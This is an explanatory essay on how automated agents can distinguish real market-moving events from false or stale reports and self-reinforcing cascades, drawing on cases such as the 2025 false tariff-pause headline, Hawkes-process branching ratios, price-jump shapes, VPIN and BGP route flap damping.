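US share prices had been falling since President Trump announced tariffs on the country's trading partners on 2 April 2025. At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 7 April, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett said the president would decide what he would decide. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces how the exchange became a headline about a pause.

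Share prices began to climb at 10:09. At 10:11 Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for all countries except China. Another market account posted the claim at 10:12. At 10:13 so did Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with 850,000 followers that often repeats Bloomberg News headlines but has no connection to the company. Its operators had first seen the headline at 10:09 and later told The Wall Street Journal that they judged it credible "given the market movement".

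At around 10:14, as CNBC's anchors tried to explain the rally on air, one of them repeated the claim. Another said they would try to find its source, but an on-screen banner soon repeated the claim too. Reuters then ran a story crediting CNBC. The website ForexLive had already warned at 10:14 that the source was unclear. At 10:33 a CNBC correspondent reported that the White House press secretary had called the story "fake news", and Reuters later withdrew its version.

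The US stock market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* describes an 8% swing in about half an hour. The S&P 500 ended the day down 0.2%.

Walter Bloomberg's owners treated the rally as a second piece of evidence for the headline, and their post then gave traders another reason to buy. But if the headline caused the rally, the rally could not also confirm it. The rally began two minutes before the earliest known post, and nobody has established why. Hammer Capital said trading desks had been sending the headline around since 10:09. Prices may instead have risen for some other reason, and the headline may have spread because it seemed to explain the rise. In either case, the rally was poor evidence of what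 Hassett had said.

Price moves do help with a different question, whether other traders already have a piece of news. *Uncertainty about What's in the Price* (Peress and Schmidt, 2023) models traders who use recent price moves to judge how new their information is. A trader with good news about a share that has just jumped should suspect that others have already traded on it, and so has reason to buy less even if the news is true.

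The quickest useful check that morning was to compare the headline with Hassett's words, which had been public for over an hour and a half. Some people did this. *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) describes X users answering doubts about the source with a clip of the Fox interview, which offered little support for the claim. An agent with a transcript could have compared the two in seconds. Hassett might have said more somewhere else, but the headline mentioned no other occasion. Finding the headline's author was much harder, and the original source is still unknown. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that verification is slow partly because the original source is often hard to find.

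On 9 April Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. An agent that had rejected the headline two days earlier was still right, because Hassett had not made the statement attributed to him. Checking a report can establish whether somebody made a statement, but not what a government will do next.

### Why five outlets can amount to one witness

By about 10:20, an agent that counted outlets could have found five carrying the tariff story. A source graph, with an arrow from each source to whoever repeated it, gives a different picture:

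```
Headline of unknown origin (10:09)
├─> Hammer Capital (10:11)
├─> second X account (10:12) ─> Walter Bloomberg (10:13) ─> CNBC (about 10:14) ─> Reuters
└─> buying ─> rising prices ─> Walter Bloomberg and CNBC
```

Some of these arrows are inferences. CNBC, for example, would not tell NPR where it got the claim. To count witnesses, the agent follows the arrows backwards from each outlet until it reaches a source with no arrow leading into it. All five outlets and the rising prices trace back to the same headline.

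Copied reports add no evidence that an event happened. If a claim starts with a 1% probability and each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, five independent reports would raise the probability to 99.9%, but five reports copied from one source would raise it only to about 9%, the same as a single report.

An outlet that repeats a claim can add evidence by checking it independently. CNBC's correspondent, for example, got an answer from the press secretary. In the graph, that answer has its own arrow from the White House. The answer outweighs all the copies of the claim because the White House knew whether it was considering a pause.

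Outlets often don't name their sources. When one doesn't, the cautious choice is to treat its report as a copy of the earliest one, though the agent will sometimes discard real corroboration this way. Identical wording is a good sign of copying, since two reporters who interview the same official separately rarely write the same sentence.

### An authentic account and a false report

The false report in 2013 came from hackers who had broken into a news agency's account, but a false report can also come from an account's real owner. On 10 March 2026, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, incorrectly posted on X that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the Strait of Hormuz. About 20 million barrels of oil a day normally pass through the strait, but the war with Iran had almost closed it, and traders had spent days betting on a long closure.

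Roytburg (2026) reports in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* that the price of West Texas Intermediate, the US benchmark crude, fell by as much as 19%, and that a fund holding oil futures lost $84 million in value in ten minutes. The tanker post disappeared within minutes, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that oil then recovered part of its losses. Energy Department staff had put the wrong caption on a video clip. In Bloomberg Law's *Wright Says He Takes 'Full Ownership' for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026), Wright blamed "a miscommunication in our department" and promised to review the department's posts himself.

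The post probably did not cause the whole 19% drop. Bloomberg Law's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) describes prices as having "extended declines" after the post appeared, so oil was already falling that day. Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) reports that the benchmark was 14% below Monday's settlement price at 1:40 p.m. Eastern time, after the post was gone, and some of that gap may have been unrelated to Wright.

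An agent that checked only whether the account was authentic would have accepted the report. It would have done better to ask who would have firsthand knowledge of an escort. The Navy, not the Energy Department, carries out escorts, so Wright was passing on somebody else's information. A statement from the Navy or the Pentagon would have corroborated the report if it did not rely on Wright's post.

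Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the claim a "pure falsehood", but they would probably have denied a real escort too. The White House's denial was much better evidence, because the administration wanted oil to flow and had good reason to announce a successful escort. Bloomberg Law's report of that denial is time-stamped 3:01 p.m. Eastern, so a careful agent may have waited over an hour for it. The post's deletion was an earlier warning, which an agent could have noticed by reloading the post before each trade.

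An agent needs to estimate how often a real event leaves a trace before it can learn much from not finding one. Most large ships broadcast their position, but Roytburg notes that most of the oil then getting through travelled on ships with their transponders off, so an escorted tanker might not appear in ship-tracking data. Suppose such a tanker would appear 95% of the time if there had been an escort, and never if there had not. Not finding one would then cut the odds of a real escort to a twentieth of what they were. If it would appear only 20% of the time, not finding one would cut the odds by just a fifth.

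### A six-year-old bankruptcy

In September 2008, traders sold shares in United Airlines because of a true Chicago Tribune story from December 2002 about its parent company's bankruptcy. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) traces how the old story spread. On Sunday 7 September 2008, it apparently appeared in a list of most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. A Google News program found it there and added it to Google's search results. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for professionals at about 10:53.

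United's shares were trading at $11.85 when they began to plunge at 10:57. They reached $3.00 at 11:00, a few minutes before a headline appeared on Bloomberg News terminals, and were back at around $8 by the time Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day. Shares in four other big US airlines had fallen by 25.6% to 31.8% at their lowest points, although the story was not about them.

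The article carried no date that tied it to 2002. Schaper reported for NPR at the time that the research firm insisted the Google version was dated 8 September 2008. A date stamp may show only when a program last found a page. The text mentioned a United share price of 97 cents, but the shares had opened that morning at around $12. An agent could have caught this mismatch with a single price lookup. Searching for the same text in an archive that went back six years would also have worked.

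### Old stories in new combinations

Archive searches can also fail when an article combines several old stories. Fedyk and Hodson (2019), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, first tested this on people. They showed 41 finance professionals 40 headlines each, 20 of which were about one invented company. Some headlines had new information, some slightly reworded an earlier headline, and some combined two or more earlier ones. Participants had ten seconds to rate how new each headline was on a seven-point scale, and the five most accurate won $90.

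The professionals rated new headlines 4.52 for novelty on average, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61. Recombinations and reprints shared the same proportion of their words with earlier headlines, so the professionals were worse at recognising old facts when those facts came from several sources. Of the 36 who finished, 72% rated recombinations as newer than reprints.

Fedyk and Hodson then examined over 17 million articles from Bloomberg terminals, published between 2000 and 2014. For each article, they found the five most similar articles about the same company from the previous three days. They counted an article as old if those five together contained at least 60% of its distinct words. They classed an old article as a reprint if one of the five contained at least 80% of these repeated words, and as a recombination otherwise. By this measure, about 70% of the articles were old, and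 about a quarter of the old ones were recombinations.

When 10% of a company's stories were recombinations instead of reprints, its share price moved by an extra 0.13 percentage points, up or down, on the next trading day. These larger moves were also more likely to reverse over the following week. *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (Tetlock, 2011) had similarly found that a share's move on a day of stale news tends to reverse the next week. The extra move alone would not prove that traders were fooled, because complicated events may produce both more summaries and bigger price moves. The reversal makes it more likely that they were. The extra reaction to recombinations grew over the period, even though reactions to old news in general shrank.

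An agent should compare an article with all the earlier ones together, because checking only the closest match would miss an article that combines several old ones. It should also search further back than three days. Fedyk and Hodson's measure would have classed the United story as new unless another paper had reprinted it that week. Matching words also fails when somebody thoroughly rewrites an old story, so an agent that can extract the facts from an article should compare those too.

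### Programs that trade on a label

Many trading programs use scores sold by companies such as RavenPack instead of reading the articles themselves. RavenPack's software scores every story on the Dow Jones Newswire for its relevance to each company it mentions and for whether the news is good or bad. Subscribers get the scores about 300 milliseconds after the story appears. The scoring is then part of the report's provenance and can introduce errors of its own.

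RavenPack later improved its software and rescored its old articles. *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) compared the two sets of scores to find the errors. It identified 20,588 articles from 2004 to 2012 that the original version had marked as highly relevant to a company and the improved version had not. RavenPack launched the service in April 2009 but also scored earlier articles. No trader could have acted on the labels of those earlier articles, so they served as a comparison group.

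After the service went live, prices moved about half a basis point further (half a cent on a $100 share) in the direction of the label in the first five seconds after a wrongly labelled article. The price began to turn back after about 30 seconds, roughly when a fast human reader could have finished the article, and most of the move was gone within two minutes. The reversal was about as large as the initial move but was not statistically significant, so the evidence that programs reacted to the labels is stronger than the evidence that people corrected the price.

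Programs also seemed to rely more on the labels in industries where the labels had recently predicted prices well. This is usually sensible, but it means that errors do the most damage where the service has the best record. The published version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020), describes the distortions as small and quickly corrected. CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, a summary for investment professionals, quotes the researchers as calling the market "quite resilient" to such errors. But the average effect is calculated from thousands of minor mistakes about single companies, and a false report that concerns the whole market can have a much larger effect, as the tariff headline did.

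### Is checking too slow?

For the fastest trading firms, some of the price adjustment can happen before anyone finishes checking a report. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that after RavenPack's launch, 35.7% of the two-minute reaction to correctly labelled news came within ten seconds, up from 28.4% before. A firm that makes its money in those ten seconds doesn't have time to call a press office before trading.

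Most of the reaction was still to come, though, and some reactions take far longer than two minutes. In *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.7 million Reuters articles about US companies from 1996 to 2022. They used a language model to turn each article into a list of numbers, then removed the part that existing data about the company could predict. What remained helped to predict the company's share returns for up to 18 months. A strategy that used this information only at the end of each month still earned unusually high returns for its risk. Prices tended to overshoot and then reverse after news on topics that attracted a lot of attention, so a delay could even help when trading on that news.

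These are averages over thousands of mostly routine stories, so they would not help someone holding shares in a company that really had gone bankrupt. United's price fell by three quarters in about three minutes, and if the story had been true, waiting for a denial would have been expensive. But the story was false, and anyone who sold at $3.00 and bought back when trading resumed paid nearly four times that price. The price also took about a week to return to the level that Carvalho and colleagues would have expected without the story, so even someone who held on through the crash lost money if they had to sell later that week.

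The objection is much weaker for checks a program can do by itself. In 2009, RavenPack's software could read and score an article in about a third of a second, and comparing a story with an archive or looking up a share price need not take much longer. Agents that aren't competing to act within the first few seconds have little reason to skip these checks. Waiting for a denial or a court filing takes minutes or hours, and whether to wait depends on how much harm the delay would do if the report were true.

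## Reading the timing and shape of a sudden move

Many sudden moves, like the 2010 crash, come with no report to check. An agent still has the market data, which show when prices changed, by how much, and whether buyers or sellers were in more of a hurry. Some researchers use such data to estimate how much of a market's recent activity was a reaction to earlier activity. Others compare prices just before and after a jump, because jumps that follow news tend to look different from other jumps.

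### The Hawkes process

The usual model for the first task is the *Hawkes process*. Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy (2015), in *Hawkes processes in finance*, trace it to the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in the early 1970s, notably to describe earthquakes and their aftershocks. The model describes the times at which events occur. In most of the market studies below, an event is a change in the *mid-price*, the average of the best bid and the best ask. Trade prices are noisier because they move between the bid and the ask as sellers and buyers alternate, even when neither quote has changed.

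The model gives the rate at which price changes arrive at time t:

rate(t) = μ + the sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all earlier price changes

The first term, μ, is the background rate of price changes, meaning those that do not depend on earlier ones. In the second term, tᵢ is the time of an earlier price change, and the *kernel* φ is the amount that change still adds to the rate. With a common choice, φ(t) = nβe^(−βt), each price change immediately raises the rate by nβ, and this increase fades exponentially at a speed set by β. If the kernel is zero, price changes arrive independently at a constant average rate, which is called a *Poisson process*.

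The area under the kernel is the *branching ratio*, n, the average number of further price changes that one price change directly triggers. Suppose one price change comes from outside. It triggers n others on average, those trigger n² more, and so on. As long as n is below 1, the whole family has an average size of

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

The average family contains 3.3 price changes when n is 0.7, and 20 when n is 0.95. Only the first change in each family came from outside, so the outside share of all activity is 1 − n and the endogenous share is n. At n = 1, which physicists call the *critical* point, the average family size is infinite. Above 1, activity can grow without limit.

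In 2010, the program paced its sales by trading volume, so each sale led it to sell further contracts in the next minute. The number of further contracts per sale is a branching ratio.

Neither term of the model matches the distinction between real events and other agents' reactions. The background rate includes sales that are not real events in the sense used here, such as a pension fund selling because it needs cash. The endogenous part includes price changes that follow one another because a single trader has split a large order into many small ones, without any other agent reacting. The model also counts every price change equally, whatever its size. An n of 0.7 therefore means that 70% of price changes followed from earlier ones, not that a cascade caused 70% of a particular fall.

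### Estimating the branching ratio

Researchers usually fit the model by searching for the values of μ, n and β that make the observed times most probable. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, found a much simpler method. Divide the recent past into windows of equal length, count the price changes in each, and calculate the mean and variance of the counts:

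n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

If the mean count is 100 and the variance is 900, n is about 1 − √(1/9), or 0.67.

The formula works because self-excitation makes price changes arrive in clusters, so the counts vary more than they would if the changes were independent. In a Poisson process, the variance equals the mean, so the formula gives zero. In a Hawkes process, the variance over a long window is the mean divided by (1 − n)², and solving for n gives the formula.

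The windows must be much longer than the time over which one price change affects the next. Shorter windows split families, which makes the estimate too low. But longer windows leave fewer counts for calculating the variance. For the E-mini, windows of 10 to 30 seconds gave results close to those of the full fitting procedure with an exponential kernel. An agent could update such an estimate continuously with almost no computing power.

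### How much trading is a reaction to other trading

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the model to about 24 million mid-price changes in the E-mini between 1998 and August 2010, using an exponential kernel and windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Their estimate of n was about 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. On this measure, more than 70% of price changes since 2007 were reactions to earlier ones. To check that n did not just reflect the amount of trading, they scattered each day's price changes at random over the day and repeated the estimate, which was far lower.

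They then compared two days in the spring of 2010 on which the E-mini fell by similar amounts on similarly heavy volume. On 27 April, the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut Greece's credit rating to BB+, and n stayed within its normal range. On 6 May, the day of the flash crash, n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at 2:45 p.m., which means the average family grew from 3.6 price changes to 20. Hardiman and Bouchaud reanalysed the crash with their shortcut and got similar results.

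This is the best-known evidence that timing alone can distinguish a real event from a cascade. It is encouraging, but Filimonov and Sornette picked two days whose causes they already knew, and two days are too few to show how often the method would be wrong. They also report that n was above its 95th percentile by about 2:30, just before the mutual fund began its large sale. By definition, one reading in 20 is that high. With a new reading every five minutes, a normal trading session would produce about four, so an agent that treated each as a warning would raise false alarms nearly every day.

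### The dispute over criticality

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. In their view, endogenous activity overwhelms the response to news, and did so before high-frequency trading became common. They used a *power-law* kernel, under which the influence of a price change fades quickly at first and then very slowly. Some of that influence lasts for days, so a 30-minute window misses it.

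To show how much this matters, they simulated markets in which n was exactly 1 and only the speed of the fastest reactions increased over the years. Filimonov and Sornette's method, applied to the simulated data, gave values below 1 that rose steadily from 1998, much like the published ones. The apparent rise in n could therefore mean that traders were reacting faster rather than reacting more. Hardiman and Bouchaud later made the same point with their shortcut. With a fixed window of 30 seconds, n rose over the years, but it stayed roughly constant when the window halved every 18 months, in step with faster trading.

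Filimonov and Sornette replied within months in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). They simulated trading days on which every price change was independent, so the true n was zero. They gave each day the average activity of a real trading day and joined the days into two-month stretches, as Hardiman and colleagues had done. The fitted n was still around 1 for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012, and the standard goodness-of-fit test did not reveal the error.

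The model overestimates n when some days are much busier than others, because it assumes a constant background rate and can explain a busy day only as self-excitation. Even modest differences have a large effect. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated stretches that both had a true n of 0.5 but background rates 40% apart, the estimate was 0.9, and when the rates were 60% apart, it was 1.

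Inaccurate timestamps cause a similar error. Exchanges bundle messages, so price changes that happened at different moments can arrive with almost the same timestamp. In a simulation with about seven independent price changes a second, treating timestamps from one-second bundles as accurate to the millisecond produced an n of about 0.86.

Both camps' criticisms are valid. Short windows miss slow feedback and make estimates of n too low, as Filimonov and Sornette had acknowledged about their own, while long windows mix quiet and busy periods and make the estimates too high. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, tried to avoid the second problem by letting the background rate vary over time, and used a statistical criterion to decide how much variation the data could support. They strongly rejected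 the hypothesis that the markets they studied were critical.

The case for n = 1 now looks weak, since a method that gives about 1 when the true value is 0 can't provide much evidence that the true value is 1. Hardiman and Bouchaud, who argued for n = 1, also wrote that the conclusion holds only if markets really follow a Hawkes process, which they doubted. Estimates from short windows are more credible, and they suggest that well over half of recent price changes in the E-mini were endogenous, but the exact figure depends too much on the method for an agent to use it as a probability. A change in n, measured with the same method in the same market, is more informative than its level.

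### Why a burst of real news looks like a cascade

Even a change in n can mislead, for the same reason that busy days misled the researchers. Suppose every price change in a market is an independent response to outside information. The average count is 50 in the half of the windows when little is happening and 150 in the half when important news is arriving, so the overall mean is 100. The variance is 2,600, of which 100 comes from random variation within each kind of window and 2,500 from the difference between them. The shortcut gives 1 − √(100/2,600), or 0.80, even though no price change triggered another.

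A full fit of the model can go wrong in the same way. In the model, the probability that a price change came from outside is μ divided by the total rate at that moment. If μ is 0.3 a second and the total rate is 1, that probability is 30%. If news arrives and the rate jumps to 6 while μ stays fixed, the probability falls to 5%. A stronger response to the news therefore raises the probability, under the model, that traders are responding to one another.

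On 18 September 2007, the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75% when investors had expected 5%, and E-mini trading surged at around 2 p.m. Hardiman and colleagues had adjusted for the time of day by using average activity over many days. Filimonov and Sornette pointed out that this adjustment counts much of such a surge as endogenous. In their own earlier work, they had left out days with scheduled economic announcements.

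An agent is less likely to mistake outside influences for a cascade if it lets the baseline rate μ follow the usual daily pattern and raises it around scheduled announcements. But if it raises μ whenever trading picks up, it will attribute cascades to outside news. The agent can't tell from timing data alone how much to raise μ, because a burst of trading fits either explanation. It also needs other evidence, such as a calendar of announcements or a news feed.

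### The shape of a single jump

The branching ratio describes a period of trading, but an agent often needs to assess a single jump. In *Stock price jumps*, Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008) examined how often jumps coincide with news. They defined a jump as a one-minute price move more than four times the share's average one-minute move over two hours. For 163 US stocks between November 2005 and June 2006, they found 177,674 jumps but only 6,443 Dow Jones news items about the companies. Even if every item had caused a jump, news would explain less than 4% of the jumps. Most items did not cause one, and a jump was only about twice as likely as usual in the two minutes after an item appeared.

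These figures depend on what counts as a jump and what counts as news. With a threshold of eight times the average move, there were about a tenth as many jumps, so news could explain up to about a third of them. To check whether news about the whole economy might account for the rest, Joulin and colleagues assumed that such news had caused every simultaneous jump in at least 10% of the stocks. This accounted for 13% of individual jumps, or 21% when they included jumps in whole sectors. By contrast, *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites several studies in which jumps tend to come shortly after news.

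The size of a jump is a useful clue to whether it came with news. According to *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010), the number of jumps above a given size falls with roughly the 2.7th power of size for jumps with news, and the fourth power for jumps without. Doubling the size threshold therefore multiplies the odds that a jump came with news by about 2.5. If these trends continued, jumps with news would outnumber the others only beyond about 60 times the average move, far outside the range anyone can check.

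Joulin and colleagues also found that markets calm down more slowly after a jump without news. The extra volatility faded in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the time since the jump, compared with 1/t after a jump with news. After 16 minutes, the extra volatility would be a quarter of its one-minute level if there was no news and a sixteenth if there was.

In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021) tested whether such differences could identify the cause of individual jumps. They used minute-by-minute data on 300 New York Stock Exchange stocks from 2015 to 2019 and Bloomberg news. They defined a jump as a one-minute move more than 4.36 times the stock's recent volatility, adjusted for the time of day. They grouped jumps that came close together, then removed market-wide events and groups too near one another to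 analyse separately. Of the remaining 106,680 groups, only 1,073 (1%) started around the time of a news item.

On average, jumps with news came abruptly and with little warning, and volatility then fell quickly to below its earlier level. Before jumps without news, volatility typically climbed slowly for up to 75 minutes, and it also took longer to fall afterwards. The Hawkes process offers an explanation for the difference. An outside shock can hit a quiet market, so only the effects of that shock have to fade. An endogenous jump occurs when the effects of many earlier price changes have built up, and those effects persist after the peak. Researchers had previously found much the same two patterns in views of YouTube videos and sales of books on Amazon.

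Individual jumps are much noisier than averages. Marcaccioli and colleagues kept only groups with at least two jumps and a reasonably good fit, which left 321 with news and 5,461 without. For each, they measured how volatility rose beforehand, how fast it fell afterwards and how lopsided the pattern was, then used a logistic regression to predict whether there had been news. Its *AUC* was 0.73, and 0.72 on jumps not used to fit it. The AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen jump with news above a randomly chosen jump without. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

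When so few jumps have news, an AUC of 0.73 can still mean many false alarms. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the jumps with news would also catch about 19% of the others. In this sample, that means about 160 correct alarms and 1,050 false ones. An alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, enough to raise the probability of news from 1% to 2.6%, or from 50% to 72%. Shape can therefore sway an agent that is already unsure, but it isn't strong evidence on its own.

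### Missing news and jumps that spread

Some of those false alarms may have been correct, because news feeds are incomplete. In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) therefore developed a method that does not learn from news labels. They collected 37,452 jumps in 301 US stocks from 2015 to 2022, with an hour of data on each side of every jump. They reduced each jump to 42 numbers using *wavelets*, short wave-like patterns that measure how much a series varies at different time scales. They then looked for the combinations of these numbers that differed most from jump to jump.

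The most important combination measured whether volatility was higher before or after the jump. It orders jumps from those Aubrun and colleagues call anticipatory, with most of the activity beforehand, through endogenous ones, which are roughly symmetric, to exogenous ones, with most of the activity afterwards. Two other combinations measured whether the price reversed around the jump and whether the jump went with or against the trend. The method has no accuracy score because it makes no prediction to compare with a correct answer, but in a test on artificial data it correctly ordered the jumps by their asymmetry.

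About half of the jumps had more activity after them than before, which would suggest an outside cause. But only 4.3% came within three minutes of a news item. Missing labels explain part of this gap. At 2:13 p.m. on 24 September 2019, for example, 248 stocks jumped in the same minute after Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. The news labels did not include the announcement because it was not about any of the companies. A program trained on those labels would have learned that this reaction to real news came from within the market.

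Expected news causes a different error. If traders know when an announcement is coming, or if somebody leaks it, activity builds up beforehand and the jump looks endogenous. This could also explain some of the anticipatory jumps, if the announcement then turned out to be unimportant.

Aubrun and colleagues suggest that contagion explains much of the rest. More than 16,000 of the jumps happened in the same minute as a jump in at least one other stock. In many of these groups of simultaneous jumps, most stocks had a sudden, exogenous-looking jump, but at least one showed the slow build-up typical of an endogenous jump. Traders may have treated that stock's move as news about the others. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the measure is noisy and can misclassify a stock, and one-minute data can't show which stock moved first.

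If they are right, a jump can be exogenous to one stock and endogenous to the market as a whole. A cascade that spreads to a new market would look like an outside shock there, so the agent should look for an earlier build-up in the markets most closely linked to its own. For instance, an agent trading individual shares in May 2010 would have needed to watch the E-mini.

An agent also can't use the shape of a move to tell true news from false. The false tweet about explosions at the White House surprised traders just as a true report would have, so there is no reason to expect a slow build-up before it. When a jump looks exogenous, traders probably reacted to something from outside, but the agent still has to check whether the reported event happened.

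### What an agent can use in time

Two of the three measures that Marcaccioli and colleagues used require data from after the jump, and the differences between jumps with and without news take time to appear. Their estimates imply that, three minutes after a jump, the extra volatility would be about 47% of its one-minute level with news and 64% without. A single stock's volatility is so erratic from minute to minute that an agent could easily miss that difference. After 30 minutes, the gap would be much clearer, at 10% and 26%, but the steepest part of the 2010 crash lasted less than four minutes.

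| Clue | When an agent has it | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise in volatility | Before the jump | A cascade | Traders may be waiting for an announcement |
| Very large move | Within a minute | News | Most large jumps still have no known news |
| Rise in n | After enough price changes to estimate it, often several minutes | A cascade | A burst of real news has the same effect |
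| Fast return to calm | After tens of minutes | News | The news may be false |

The slow rise in volatility is probably the most useful of these, because an agent can measure it before the jump. A calendar of scheduled announcements would remove some false alarms. Marcaccioli and colleagues did not report how well their method works with pre-jump data alone, but its accuracy would almost certainly be lower than 0.73.

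Estimating n requires a reasonable number of price changes. In 2010 the E-mini averaged about 350 every ten minutes, so a window of a few minutes held enough for only a rough estimate. During the crash, up to 194 occurred in a single second. An agent could then have estimated n much faster, but the bundled timestamps would have been a serious problem at that speed, and prices were already falling.

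### VPIN and the search for an early warning

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed another measure, the *volume-synchronized probability of informed trading* (VPIN), which is based on the balance between buying and selling. It is designed to warn, during trading, that market makers may be dealing with better-informed traders. Market makers lose money to such traders and may withdraw if they lose too much. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) cites a finding by Easley and his colleagues that VPIN showed this danger growing before the crash of 6 May 2010.

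*Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) gives the formula. An agent divides trading into buckets and averages the imbalance over the most recent ones:

VPIN = average of |buy volume − sell volume| / total volume

VPIN groups trades into buckets of equal volume, which fill faster when trading is heavy. If buyers initiated 700 of the 1,000 trades in a bucket and sellers 300, the imbalance is 0.4. VPIN's inventors suggested using buckets that each hold a fiftieth of a normal day's volume and averaging the imbalance over 50 buckets, according to *Optimal Execution with Dynamic Order Flow Imbalance* (2014).

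With these settings, VPIN responds slowly to a sudden change. Suppose the imbalance has been 0.2 in every bucket and then jumps to 0.8. After ten more buckets, or a fifth of a normal day's trading, VPIN has risen only to 0.32, so it is better suited to detecting a gradual build-up than to explaining a sudden move.

Public trade data often do not show whether the buyer or the seller initiated a trade, so the agent has to infer it. A popular method, bulk volume classification, infers it from the price change over a short interval. When the price falls sharply, this method classifies most of the volume as selling, even if buyers initiated many of the trades, so part of VPIN's rise reflects only the price fall itself.

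*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises a broader criticism by the economists Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko, who found that VPIN's ability to forecast trouble comes largely from its mechanical link to how intensely people are trading. If so, an agent could get most of the same warning from trading activity. Easley and his colleagues dispute this. Until somebody settles the question, an agent should compare VPIN with volume and volatility on its own data, and use VPIN only if it forecasts trouble better than they do.

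Even if VPIN's inventors are right, a high value doesn't show that informed trading is taking place, because one large order with no private information behind it, like the mutual fund's in 2010, can also produce one. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* uses its own related measure, which compares the observed imbalance with a randomised benchmark. It treats the result as an upper limit on informed trading, because an uninformed trader who splits a large order into pieces also creates a one-sided stream of orders.

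Researchers are still developing real-time scores of this kind. *ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes one for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The score is meant to detect trading on leaked information, and it assumes that informed traders change the joint pattern of orders and prices in a way that is immediately visible in order-book data. This is closer to detecting a real event early than to recognising a cascade. Prediction markets are a good place to test such a score because the outcome of each contract eventually becomes public, so researchers can check whether high scores came before real events or before moves that later reversed.

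## The same problem in networks, cloud services and power grids

Engineers who run networks, cloud services and power grids have an advantage over traders because they can often trace a disturbance to its original cause afterwards. A failed cable leaves an entry in a log, and a simulator can replay the failure with one part changed. Their records include many cases where automated agents counted one fault as several or took working machines out of service.

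### Routers that count one fault as many

The Internet consists of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and through which chain of networks. When a router's best route changes, it sends its neighbours an update, and they may then change their own routes and send updates too. A single cable that keeps failing and recovering can create work for distant routers.

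In the mid-1990s, operators introduced *route flap damping* to contain such faults. A router keeps a penalty score for each route it receives from each neighbour. Every change to the route, or flap, adds points, and the score decays over time. If the score passes a limit, the router suppresses the route, or stops using it, until the score drops to a second, lower limit. Damping is meant to block persistently unstable routes and leave alone those that fail only occasionally.

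*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) shows how the method fails. In its example, routers 1 to 5 are all connected to one another. Only router 1 has a link to a certain destination, and a sixth router, X, can reach that destination only through router 5. When the link fails, router 1 withdraws its route. Router 2 had earlier announced a path to the destination, so router 5 switches to that path and announces the change to X. But router 2's path also ran through router 1, so it no longer works. Router 5 announces two more broken paths, each longer than the last, before it withdraws the route. Engineers call this search *path exploration*.

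Router X has now received three changes of path and one withdrawal, all from one failure. With the default settings on Cisco routers at the time, a change of path cost 500 points and a withdrawal 1,000. The limit for suppression was 2,000, the limit for reuse was 750, and the score halved every 15 minutes. Ignoring the small decay between updates, the score and the resulting wait are

score = 3 × 500 + 1,000 = 2,500

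wait = 15 × log₂(2,500 / 750) ≈ 26 minutes

If the link recovers after two minutes, X ignores a working route for another 24 minutes. Juniper's routers had a higher limit of 3,000 but also added 1,000 points when a route came back. That would take the score to nearly 3,500, so they would suppress the route too. In simulations of larger groups of routers, one failure and recovery left X without a route for up to an hour. With damping switched off, X had a route again within 30 seconds.

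The failure in this example was a real event, so X was right to react, but it mistakenly treated four updates as four faults. In the terms used earlier for correlated evidence, the effective number of updates was one.

### When recovery looks like another fault

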